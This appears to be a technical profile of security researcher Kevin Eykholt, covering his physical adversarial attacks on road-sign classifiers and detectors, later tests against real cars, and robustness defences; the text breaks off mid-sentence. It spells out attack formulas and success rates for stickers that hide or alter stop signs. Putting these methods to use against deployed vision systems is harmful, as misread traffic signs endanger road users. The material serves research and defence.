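# Kevin Eykholt: from road-sign attacks at the University of Michigan to AI security at IBM Research

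## Who is Kevin Eykholt, and how did he get from Michigan to IBM?

Kevin Eykholt is a computer security researcher at IBM Research. He studies how attackers can make machine learning systems fail, and what defenders can do about it. His best-known work dates from his doctoral years at the University of Michigan. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put stickers on a real stop sign that made image classifiers label it as a speed limit sign. Eykholt is joint first author of the nine-author paper. His first papers at Michigan were about databases, phones and smart homes rather than machine learning.

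### Some terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The alteration itself is the perturbation. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, give a formal definition. Let $f$ be the true labelling of all inputs, $F$ the labelling that the model has learned, and $B(x,\epsilon)$ the set of inputs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of an input $x$. An input $z$ in $B(x,\epsilon)$ is an adversarial example if

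$$F(x)=f(x)=f(z) \quad\text{but}\quad F(z)\neq F(x).$$

Under this definition, the model labels the original correctly, the altered version still deserves the same label, and the model gives it a different one. Their examples are a handwritten 4 that a model classifies as an 8 after slight changes to the pixels, and a stop sign that a model classifies as a German "keep left" sign. Stickers on a road sign fit the definition only loosely because anyone can see them, but they meet the second condition, since a person still reads the sign as a stop sign.

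An evasion attack feeds adversarial examples to a trained model. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from poisoning, where the attacker slips bad data into the training set, and from model theft, where the attacker reconstructs a model by observing its answers. Evasion was the first kind of attack researchers discussed, and nearly all of Eykholt's own work on attacks is about evasion.

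Whether an attack counts as a danger depends on its threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. In a white-box setting the attacker knows the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training has set. That knowledge is worth a lot, because it lets the attacker compute the gradient: for every pixel, the direction of change that makes the model's answer worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual white-box attack, applies this over and over:

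$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the true label $y$. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Clipping then keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value, so the picture still looks the same to a person.

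In *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues, including Eykholt, tested a classifier for German road signs. It labelled 98% of the ordinary test images correctly, but only 19% after ten steps of PGD, which changed no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to attack a model in a black-box setting, where the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. The attacker can query the model many times and estimate the gradient from its outputs, which is easier if the model returns a probability for every label than if it returns only its top choice. The attacker can also build adversarial examples against a substitute model and try them on the real one, because an input that fools one model often fools others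 trained on the same data. The first method leaves a record of queries and the second may need none, which matters a good deal when judging how an attack would work in practice.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Mathematically it is a contest between two players:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

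The attacker picks the perturbation $\delta$ in an allowed set $S$ that increases the loss most, and the defender adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to keep the average loss low despite these perturbations. In the road-sign experiment of Vaishnavi and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 19% to 55%, which still left more than four in ten attacked signs misread. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 98% to about 90%.

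Training this way is also slow, because the defender has to run an attack at every step. It protects only the model being trained, so the defender has to repeat the process for a new architecture. The model tends to resist the kind of attack used in training better than other kinds. In much of his later defensive work, Eykholt tries to reduce these problems.

The last distinction is between a classifier, which gives one label to a cropped image, and an object detector, which finds and labels every object in a whole scene. According to slides on the road-sign work from a University of Washington course, the detector YOLO v2 divides the scene into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, for a total of 1,805 candidate boxes per image. Each box comes with five numbers for its position, its size and the chance that it holds any object, plus a probability for each of 80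 kinds of object. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from YOLO has to keep the "stop sign" probability low in every box, rather than change a single label as with a classifier. The detector can also use context, such as the road around the sign.

### From databases and smart homes to road signs

The earliest entry on dblp's *Kevin Eykholt* page, part of a large bibliography of computer science, has nothing to do with security. It is a one-page item from a 2013 signal-processing conference, "A Matlab toolbox for visualization of image manifolds", which Eykholt wrote with Marco Duarte. Matlab is a programming environment for numerical work. An image manifold is the set of pictures that results from varying a few things about a scene, such as the angle of the camera. Each picture may have thousands of pixels, but the set as a whole has only as many dimensions as there are things to vary.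 (The road-sign attack later turned on a related fact, that one object yields many different pictures. This may be a coincidence.)

UMass Amherst's *Marco Duarte* page lists Duarte as an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering. Eykholt was probably a student at Amherst, quite possibly an undergraduate, when the two wrote the paper, but this is only a guess based on Duarte's job. Eykholt's speaker biography begins with the Michigan doctorate and mentions no earlier degree.

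At Michigan, Eykholt worked with Atul Prakash, a computer science professor whose interests include the security of cyber-physical systems, which are computers that sense and control things in the physical world. Four publications from 2017 and 2018 show what training in systems security involved in Prakash's group.

The paper with Eykholt as first author, *Ensuring Authorized Updates in Multi-user Database-Backed Applications* (Eykholt, Prakash and Mozafari, 2017), is about databases. It addresses a problem in any web application with many users, which is how to let each user change only the records they have a right to change. Developers often rely on views, stored queries that show each user a permitted slice of the data. Views work well for controlling what people read, but controlling what they write is harder because when a view combines several tables, the database often cannot determine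 how to apply a change to the underlying tables.

The paper introduced SafeD, a system that enforces access rules on updates. SafeD slowed transactions by about 6% on the MySQL database, which had no such access control of its own. Postgres did have it, and there SafeD was roughly ten times faster than the built-in mechanism, but only for rules that required joining tables. The paper appeared at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

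Amir Rahmati and Earlence Fernandes, two of Prakash's other doctoral students, co-authored the remaining three with Eykholt. Heimdall (2017) was a framework for collecting implicit preferences, the tastes that recommendation systems infer from people's behavior, while respecting privacy. An essay in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* the same year discussed whether research on the Internet of Things, meaning networked household and industrial devices, was a rehash of old security ideas or posed new intellectual problems. Tyche (2018) was a permission scheme for smart homes that tied what an app may do to the risk involved. For example, unlocking the front door is riskier than dimming a lamp.

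The road-sign work grew out of this setting. Prakash's faculty page lists it under Internet of Things security, next to an analysis of the SmartThings smart-home platform and a tool for patching apps that control household devices. Rahmati and Fernandes also co-wrote it. Work on the two subjects overlapped in time. The first preprint of the sticker attack dates from July 2017, a month after the Heimdall paper and a month before the database paper, and the Tyche paper came out the following year.

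Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) explained the attack to general readers in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, on the robotics site Robohub. Every publication dblp lists for Eykholt after Tyche relates to machine learning.

Eykholt seems to have come to machine learning from systems security, and that order matters for what he later argued. Someone who has worked on database permissions is used to asking what an attacker can reach and which other safeguards stand in the way. In 2024, Eykholt and colleagues asked the same question about the whole study of evasion attacks.

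### The dissertation and the move to IBM

In his 2019 dissertation, *Designing and Evaluating Physical Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Eykholt argued that despite wide interest in adversarial examples, few researchers had studied them in the physical world, and those who had lacked sound methods for attacking real systems. The first half sets out the requirements for a physical attack and presents RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), the algorithm behind the stop-sign stickers. It includes results against classifiers and against object detectors, which researchers had until then thought resistant. The second half proposes a defence in which a model also uses features that a person would recognise and that a limited attacker cannot easily change, such as the colour of a sign. Both halves concentrate on traffic signs because, Eykholt wrote, mistakes in autonomous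 driving can kill people.

Most of the dissertation had already come out in papers. The attacks appeared in 2017 and 2018. The defence appeared in a December 2018 preprint by Eykholt and Prakash, and then in May 2019 with more authors. The dissertation matters mainly because it brings the attacks and the defence together, and Eykholt has worked on both attack and defence ever since.

Prakash was Eykholt's adviser. Prakash's faculty page, *Atul Prakash*, lists Eykholt among former doctoral students, along with Rahmati and Fernandes. Prakash also co-authored every paper that dblp lists for Eykholt from 2017 to 2019, and none after that. The faculty page dates the doctorate to 2018, but the later date is better supported, because dblp gives it and Eykholt still listed a Michigan address on papers from May, September and November 2019.

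Those addresses also help to date his move to IBM, though only roughly. The November 2019 preprint by Vaishnavi and colleagues lists him at Michigan. An undated speaker biography places him at IBM but doesn't say when he joined. It accompanied *Revisiting the adversarial machine learning threat landscape*, a talk at Stony Brook University in which he questioned the field's reliance on white-box tests. His first paper with the IBM researchers Taesung Lee, Jiyong Jang and Ian Molloy, who became regular co-authors, came out in December 2020, so he probably changed jobs between late 2019 and the end of 2020. He could have moved somewhat earlier, because authors often list the institution where they did the work even after they leave it.

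The Stony Brook biography also comes closest to a statement of purpose. As an attacker, Eykholt is interested in whether the threat models that researchers assume are feasible. As a defender, he wants simple, scalable techniques that people can easily deploy, and he holds that a complicated method is not always the best one, "especially when trying to get others to use it". This is an industrial researcher's outlook, though the careful accounting of slowdowns in the database paper suggests that he had some of it before he left the university.

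Eykholt kept publishing with Rahmati, a member of his Michigan circle who had become an assistant professor at Stony Brook, often with Rahmati's colleague Pratik Vaishnavi as first author. Eykholt's work since 2020 therefore comes from two overlapping teams, one at IBM and one at Stony Brook.

The latest firm date for Eykholt at IBM is October 2024, when the preprint gave his affiliation as IBM Research and included an IBM email address. In his list of students, Prakash describes him as a researcher at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center and gives the location as Burlington, Massachusetts. The list includes students who graduated in 2025, so Prakash has updated it since the preprint, but Eykholt's entry may be older than the newest ones.

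## How did the stop-sign attack work, and what did it show?

Eight researchers at four universities wrote the first preprint on the road-sign attack, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017). Eykholt and Prakash were at Michigan. Ivan Evtimov, Earlence Fernandes and Tadayoshi Kohno were at the University of Washington, Bo Li and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amir Rahmati at Stony Brook. Evtimov is listed first because the names are in alphabetical order, according to a footnote.

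The version published in 2018 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, added a ninth author, Chaowei Xiao, and changed the author order. It listed Eykholt first and Evtimov as an equal contributor, which suggests that the two led the work together. Author order doesn't show who devised the algorithm, wrote the code or ran the tests. Eykholt based half of his dissertation on the attack, which suggests that he did much of the work, but Evtimov may have done just as much.

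### From pixels to stickers

An attacker using PGD can change every pixel in an image file, but someone attacking a road sign can change only the sign. A camera then photographs the sign from distances and angles the attacker doesn't control, in varying light, against changing backgrounds, and perhaps through dirt. In earlier work by other researchers, printed adversarial images had fooled a classifier through a phone camera, but those perturbations covered the background as well as the object, and an attacker on a street can't alter the background.

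Printing also adds errors, because printers can't produce every colour that a screen can, and they reproduce others inexactly. A change too faint for a person to notice may also be too faint for a camera to pick up from across a road.

RP2 turns most of these obstacles into terms of one formula. This is the form that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, later gave for it:

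$$\arg\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}(M_x\cdot\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The expression "arg min over $\delta$" means the algorithm searches for the perturbation $\delta$, a grid of colour changes, that makes the sum of the three terms as small as possible.

The mask $M_x$ is a grid of ones and zeros. Multiplying the perturbation $\delta$ by it removes every change outside the permitted area, including any in the background. The attacker also chooses the mask's shape, which is how the stickers came to look like graffiti or abstract art.

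The first term measures the size of what remains. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ adds up the changes over all the pixels, and $p$ determines how they are added. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the changes small.

NPS is the non-printability score. For each colour $\hat p$ in the perturbation, it multiplies together the distances to every colour $p'$ in a set $P$ that the printer can produce, and then adds up the results:

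$$\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)=\sum_{\hat p\in\delta}\;\prod_{p'\in P}\lvert\hat p-p'\rvert$$

If a colour exactly matches a printable one, one of the distances is zero, so the whole product is zero. Colours far from anything printable raise the score, so the algorithm avoids them.

The last term accounts for distance, angle and light. $X^V$ is a set of photographs of the real sign under different conditions, $x_i$ is one of them, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. The alignment function $T_i$ turns and scales the perturbation to match the sign in photograph $x_i$. The classifier is $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45". The loss $J$ measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. A perturbation that works only from straight ahead has a high loss on the other photographs, so the algorithm arrives at one that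 works across the set.

No term deals directly with the camera's limits, which the team handled mainly by making the stickers plainly visible. Drivers will probably take them for vandalism, though the team ran no user study to check this.

### The tests

The team found no public classifier for US road signs, so they trained a small network, LISA-CNN, to classify 32-by-32-pixel images as one of 17 common signs. The training and test data totaled about 4,600 images, and the network classified 91% of the test images correctly. They trained a second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, on a German road-sign dataset with US stop signs added.

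The team applied perturbations in two ways. For the poster attack, they printed a whole sign at full size, with slight changes all over it, and laid it over the real one. For the sticker attacks, they cut out only the altered patches and used the rest of the print as a stencil to position them. The graffiti stickers spelled "LOVE HATE", and the art stickers were two black and two white rectangles.

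The team then photographed each sign with a phone from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre, and did the same with an unaltered sign. Their success rate is

$$\frac{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(A(c))=y^*\ \text{and}\ f_\theta(c)=y\}}{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(c)=y\}}$$

where $C$ is the set of photographs of the clean sign, $A(c)$ is the photograph of the altered sign from the same position as $c$, $y$ is the true label, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ counts 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. A position counts only if the classifier reads the clean sign correctly there, so the attack gets no credit for mistakes the classifier would have made anyway.

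A poster attack on a right-turn sign shows how this works. The aim was to make LISA-CNN read the sign as a stop sign by altering only the arrow. It read the clean sign correctly from all 15 positions, so the denominator is 15. In the published version, it read the altered sign as "stop" from 11 positions, "added lane" from three and "yield" from one. The targeted success rate is therefore 11/15, or 73.33%, even though the classifier was wrong every time. (The first preprint had 10 "stop" and five "added lane".)

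The stop-sign attacks aimed to have the sign classified as "speed limit 45". The poster and the art stickers succeeded from all 15 positions, and the graffiti stickers succeeded from 10 (66.67%). In the preprint's results, the graffiti stickers worked from only one of five angles at five feet, but from nine of the ten positions at ten feet or more.

The classifier also had lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Its confidence averaged 96.8% on the clean sign, 80.5% on the poster, 62.4% on the art stickers and 47.9% on the graffiti.

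The team also filmed from a moving car. With the art stickers on the sign, LISA-CNN classified it as "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of the frames tested. GTSRB-CNN misclassified the sign with art stickers in 80% of the photographs from fixed positions and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

Fifteen photographs of one sign is a small sample. Even if the photographs were independent, which they were not, an attack with a true success rate of 82% would succeed in all 15 about one time in twenty. The results are strong evidence that a sticker attack can work on a real object, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

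### What the tests left out

The team attacked classifiers that it had trained itself and did not test any car's algorithms, although the security blog Schneier on Security, in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), described the work as confusing "the road sign detection algorithms of self-driving cars". The team had white-box access to its classifiers. Evtimov and colleagues defended that access by arguing that an attacker can often build a similar model by probing the real one, and that defenders should prepare for the strongest attacker. Eykholt later questioned this kind of assumption.

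The drive-by tests ran at 0 to 20 miles per hour. The team took its fixed-position photographs from no more than 40 feet away, although by its own figures a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 45 feet to stop.

The most serious limit was that the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before giving it to the classifiers, whereas a car's camera captures the whole street. When the researchers cropped pseudo-randomly instead, the targeted success rate of the art stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN.

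### The objection from Illinois

Four researchers at the University of Illinois thought the cropping undermined the whole result. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), some of them had already tried to fool the YOLO detector with printed stop signs and concluded that physical attacks on detectors don't work, probably because the distance keeps changing as the car moves. The RP2 preprint was partly an answer to that paper.

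In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) then ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's own images and videos. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. They also found the signs in full-resolution video that the RP2 team supplied on request.

Lu and colleagues argued that an attack on a road-sign classifier is of little interest in itself, because no application needs to label pictures that contain almost nothing but a sign. They also offered reasons why the classifier had been easier to fool:

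- Cropping tightly and resizing removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the claim that RP2 withstands both was open to doubt.
- A detector draws its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern turns up in a different place within the box each time.
- A detector works with more pixels than 32 by 32, and it can use the surroundings of the sign.

In the random-crop tests, looser crops partly weakened the attack, which supports the point about imprecise boxes. But the attack hardly affected the detectors, so resolution or context probably mattered too.

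The two sides disagreed less than the titles suggest. The first preprint had explicitly left attacks on detectors to future work. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

### The attack on detectors

In December 2017 the RP2 team, now with Florian Tramèr of Stanford, published *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). They put new stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it, and the object detector YOLO v2 recognized the sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. The same month, the critics Lu, Sibai and Fabry published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), in which they also fooled detectors with physical stop signs.

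The full account, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, followed at the 2018 USENIX Workshop on Offensive Technologies (WOOT), with Eykholt as first author. Eykholt and colleagues made three changes to RP2. The first was to the loss. One confident box is enough to reveal the sign to YOLO v2, so the new loss is the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

$$J_{\text{hide}}=\max_{s,\,b}\;p_{s,b}$$

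Here $s$ runs over the cells of YOLO's grid, $b$ runs over the boxes in each cell, and $p_{s,b}$ is the probability that the detector gives to "stop sign" for that box. The algorithm repeatedly lowers whichever probability is highest, until all of them are below the threshold at which YOLO reports an object, which is 25% by default.

The second change was to place and rotate the sign at random in every round of the optimisation, because in early trials the perturbations stopped working as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture. Lu and colleagues had predicted that a successful pattern would need to withstand such shifts.

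The third change replaced the norm with total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This favours smooth patches over speckled ones, which blur away at a distance.

The team filmed each sign starting 30 feet away and stopping when the sign left the camera's view. They computed the perturbations with full access to YOLO v2, then ran videos of the altered signs through Faster R-CNN as a black-box test. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign.

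| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% (202 of 236) | 85.0% (210 of 247) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% (156 of 215) | 63.5% (146 of 230) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% (189 of 220) | 58.9% (146 of 248) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% (84 of 209) | 18.9% (47 of 249) |

This answers the objection as Lu and colleagues had put it, because it shows that physical patterns can fool a detector. Another group independently reached the same conclusion in *ShapeShifter* (2018), an attack on Faster R-CNN that replaces the whole face of the sign.

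The attack was much less effective in the outdoor black-box tests, though, which were the closest to a real attack. The Faster R-CNN results may even overstate how well the stickers worked, because that detector reported an object only at 80% confidence or more. The paper also gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so it is hard to tell how many misses the perturbation caused.

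The team also tested the reverse, a "creation attack" that makes a detector report stop signs where there are none. With several stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The team called these results preliminary.

In a December 2017 Robohub post, Evtimov and colleagues had written that a real autonomous vehicle would not see such a stop sign, "possibly leading to a crash at an intersection". The WOOT paper was more careful, noting that the team had attacked the detector in isolation and leaving open whether the attack would work against a car's full control system. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objected that putting a bag over a stop sign is easier.

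### What happens on real cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the best test so far of the open question in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drove four recent car models from popular US brands at 5 miles per hour past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. They tried three published attacks that hide signs from detectors, including the WOOT version of RP2. Nobody had released code for that version, so they rebuilt it with advice from its authors. The rebuilt attack fooled the original detector about as often as the first one had (60.5% against 63.5%).

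They tested 30 combinations of attack, car, sign type and substitute model, three times each. Only two combinations (6.67%) worked. One was RP2 computed against Faster R-CNN, which hid a stop sign from one car in all three runs but failed on the other car that recognises stop signs and on every speed limit sign.

The attack can work on a car that people drive, which the 2018 tests could not show, but it doesn't work on most such cars.

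Wang and colleagues think one reason is memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove on. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory when they reached its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed during every stretch of the approach in which the car could otherwise detect it. The overall chance of success is roughly the product of the chances for each stretch, so an attack that works half the time in each of five stretches hides the sign for the whole approach only about 3% of the time ($0.5^5$).

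By this measure, RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even with white-box access. The attack was weakest between 5 and 10 metres, where it hid the sign in only 10% of frames.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because RP2 fooled one of the cars with a memory but failed on the other car that recognises stop signs, which had none. Hidden differences between commercial models and the academic ones used to compute the attack probably matter at least as much.

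Memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because the car has to be fooled only once. In the same study, RP2 posters designed to look like stop signs to a detector scored an estimated 98.2% with white-box access. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested fake signs on real vehicles. Its attack uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a detector takes for a traffic sign. Two production vehicles displayed the nonexistent sign in 97% of runs. The method differs from RP2, but it has the same goal as the creation attack that Eykholt and colleagues had treated as secondary.

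Wang and colleagues did not test the attack that made the work famous, in which a stop sign is misread as a speed limit sign. They left it to future work, and expect the outcome to depend on whether a later reading of a sign overrides an earlier one in the car's memory. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), by a different group, provides older evidence that a commercial system can misread one sign as another. That group used altered speed limit signs to fool a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, without access to its model.

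Academic classifiers are still easy to fool. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers put two RP2 patches on a real "speed limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of it. Four modern image classifiers, each shown the sign from four distances, read it correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. With the researchers' defence added, they read it correctly in 12. The researchers had computed the patches against other models, so an attacker with direct access to the defended classifiers might do better. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), researchers replaced stickers with a rotating infrared display that an attacker can switch on and off remotely. Placed in front of a real stop sign, the display fooled one classifier at least 41% of the time and another at least 99.7% of the time.

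A self-driving car may still drive correctly when its recognition system fails. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tested patches on pedestrians' T-shirts that were meant to make a self-driving car detect a stop sign and brake. In several tests, the model often reported a stop sign but the vehicle did not stop. The researchers could not explain why and left the question to future work.

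## What has he built to defend and test AI systems?

The defence in Eykholt's dissertation relies on features that a limited attacker can't easily change. A stop sign with slightly altered pixels, for instance, is still red and eight-sided. Eykholt and his colleagues called the method robust feature augmentation in their 2019 paper. The paper lists its six authors alphabetically, so Eykholt's name coming first is little evidence that he led the work, but he probably did, since the work is part of his dissertation.

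### Colour, shape and rounding

The method starts with a program that extracts a feature from the image, such as the main colour of the sign. A table then lists the labels that go with that feature. In the team's example, red leaves "stop" and "do not enter". Another feature, such as shape, gives another list, and the final answer must be on both:

$$C(x)=G_1(T_1(x))\cap G_2(T_2(x))$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ extract the features from image $x$, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ turn each feature into a list of possible labels. If the attacker can't change either feature, the lists stay the same, and so does the answer.

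Colour and shape may still leave several possible labels. An ordinary classifier can then run alongside, and the system checks whether the classifier's label is one of them. If the classifier labels a red sign "keep right", which is a blue sign in Germany, the mismatch signals an error, and the system can pass the image to a person. The check cannot detect an attack that makes one red sign look like another.

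The team tested the colour check on a classifier trained on US and German signs. They used PGD to make the classifier label stop signs as blue or yellow signs, and succeeded about 16,000 times. In about 94% of those cases the colour program still reported red, which would have exposed the attack.

That figure makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the attack targeted only the classifier. When the team looked for equally small changes that would fool the colour program, it resisted them on only about 75% of the stop-sign images. The failures were mostly on dark or otherwise poor pictures. The team also altered image files rather than real signs, so the test doesn't show how well the check would work against stickers.

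The paper's best-known result, a 14-fold cut in training time, comes from rounding, not from colour or shape. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the team rounded every pixel to pure black or pure white before classifying the image. About 90% of the pixels are already close to black or white. If 0 is the background and 1 is ink, an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.3 can raise a background pixel to 0.3, which rounds back to 0.

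The table shows ordinary accuracy and adversarial accuracy, which is the share of images the model still labels correctly under attack. Adversarial training used image changes of up to 0.3.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, changes up to 0.3 | Under attack, changes up to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding only | 98.9% | 74.6% | 64.1% |
| Adversarial training only | 98.0% | 89.7% | 34.9% |
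| Both | 99.3% | 91% | 87.1% |

A standard model with neither defence scored 0% under the 0.3 attack. A model with both defences reached 90% adversarial accuracy after 19 minutes of training, compared with 273 minutes for adversarial training alone.

Rounding can also make a model look safer than it is, because it leaves PGD without a usable gradient. The team therefore gave PGD an approximate gradient for the combined model.

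The MNIST result may not carry over well to other tasks, because handwritten digits, unlike street scenes, are almost black and white to begin with. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that people may not be able to pick out robust features for every task.

### Stronger guarantees for worse mistakes

Adversarial training shows only that a model resists the attacks people have tried. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the model's answer. *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* (2020), Eykholt's first paper with his regular IBM co-authors, was an attempt to provide such guarantees with less loss of accuracy. Shiqi Wang of Columbia University was first author and Eykholt second.

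Verifiable training, the existing method they built on, works with margins. For an image with true label $y$, the margin against another label $i$ is the model's score for $y$ minus its score for $i$. The method calculates a lower bound on that margin over every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$:

$$\underline{m}_i(x,\epsilon)\;\le\;\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\big(f_y(x')-f_i(x')\big)$$

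If the bound is above zero for every wrong label, no permitted perturbation can change the model's answer. Training adjusts the model to raise these bounds.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this raised a small network's error rate on ordinary images from about 22% to 57%, and the guarantee still covered only about 30% of the test images. Wang and colleagues blamed these results on similar classes. The certified model mistook dogs for cats 34% of the time but for cars only 7% of the time. Demanding a wide safety margin between dogs and cats damages the model, and confusing them often matters less than confusing a dog with a car. In their driving example, reading "speed limit 40" as "speed limit 30" changes the car's speed, while reading it as "stop" brings the car to a sudden halt.

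Their method, adaptive verifiable training, groups similar classes automatically. On CIFAR-10 this separated the animals from the vehicles. It then sets a large $\epsilon$ between groups and a small one, or none, within them. One version trains a single model on the sum of two losses:

$$L=L_{\text{outer}}(\epsilon_{\text{large}})+L_{\text{inner}}(\epsilon_{\text{small}})$$

The outer loss counts only the margins against classes in other groups, and the inner loss counts only those against classes in the same group. The other version is a decision tree of small networks. The top network classifies the input as an animal or a vehicle, and the networks below it narrow down the class.

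The standard method misclassified 57% of ordinary images. When the guarantee covered only confusion between animals and vehicles, the single model misclassified 44% and the tree 26%. The tree could not guarantee the right group for 20% of images, compared with 25% for the standard method. The tree was therefore more accurate without weakening the guarantee between groups, but this version does not guarantee that a perturbation won't make it mistake a dog for a cat. When the team restored a small guarantee within the larger groups, the tree's error rate rose to 37%.

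The approach depends on mix-ups between similar-looking classes causing little harm. This seems reasonable for two speed limits but not for left-turn and right-turn arrows. Users can define the groups themselves, which would help in such cases.

### Passing robustness from one model to another

Companies often replace their models, and repeating robust training each time is expensive. In three papers with Pratik Vaishnavi as first author and Eykholt as second, the Stony Brook team studied whether they could transfer robustness from an existing model to a new one.

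Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, began with a "teacher" that had already gone through adversarial training. They then trained a new "student" model on ordinary images only, with this loss:

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(S(x),y\big)+L_R\big(g_S(x),g_T(x)\big)$$

The term $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The term $L_R$ measures how far the student's internal description of the image, $g_S(x)$, is from the teacher's, $g_T(x)$. Both descriptions come from the layer just before the output. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Training the student uses no adversarial examples, so it takes little more computation than usual.

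Other researchers had already trained the student to copy the teacher's final answers. Vaishnavi and colleagues repeated that experiment and found that much of the apparent robustness came from gradients too small for the attack to use. Once they corrected for this, one such student scored less than 3% under attack, compared with 46% for a student that copied the internal description from the same type of teacher.

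The next table compares ways to train ResNet50, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Minutes | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1,808 | 85.5% | 48.4% |
| Fast adversarial training | 193 | 83.7% | 50.5% |
| Free adversarial training | 58 | 77.7% | 45.2% |
| Robust Representation Matching | 32 | 80.3% | 48.7% |

"Free" adversarial training saves time by using one gradient calculation both to attack the model and to train it. "Fast" adversarial training is the standard method with engineering shortcuts, which the team also applied to the free method and to their own. The reported speedup of about 1.8 times is relative to the free method and excludes the time spent training the teacher. With that time included, the team's method took about as long as the free method, though the student was more accurate. Fast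 adversarial training took longer but did better than the student on both measures.

The speedup of about 18 times comes from Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes. Standard adversarial training of ResNet50 took 254 hours, and training the student took 14. If the teacher's training is included, the speedup is 5.4 times. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.5% to 88.2%, and accuracy under attack fell from 84.4% to 67.9%, so the student made about twice as many mistakes under attack. Vaishnavi and colleagues described the average loss across two models as modest, but this seems like a lot of accuracy to lose in a safety-critical system.

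Transfer also works poorly from a complex teacher to a simple student. AlexNet, an older and simpler network, reached only 52% accuracy under attack with a ResNet50 teacher, compared with 75% when the team trained it adversarially. This makes the method less useful for shrinking a robust model to fit a small device.

Later that year, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, did the same for certified robustness. They used randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many copies of an image with random noise added and the most common label wins. The guarantee covers every perturbation up to the radius

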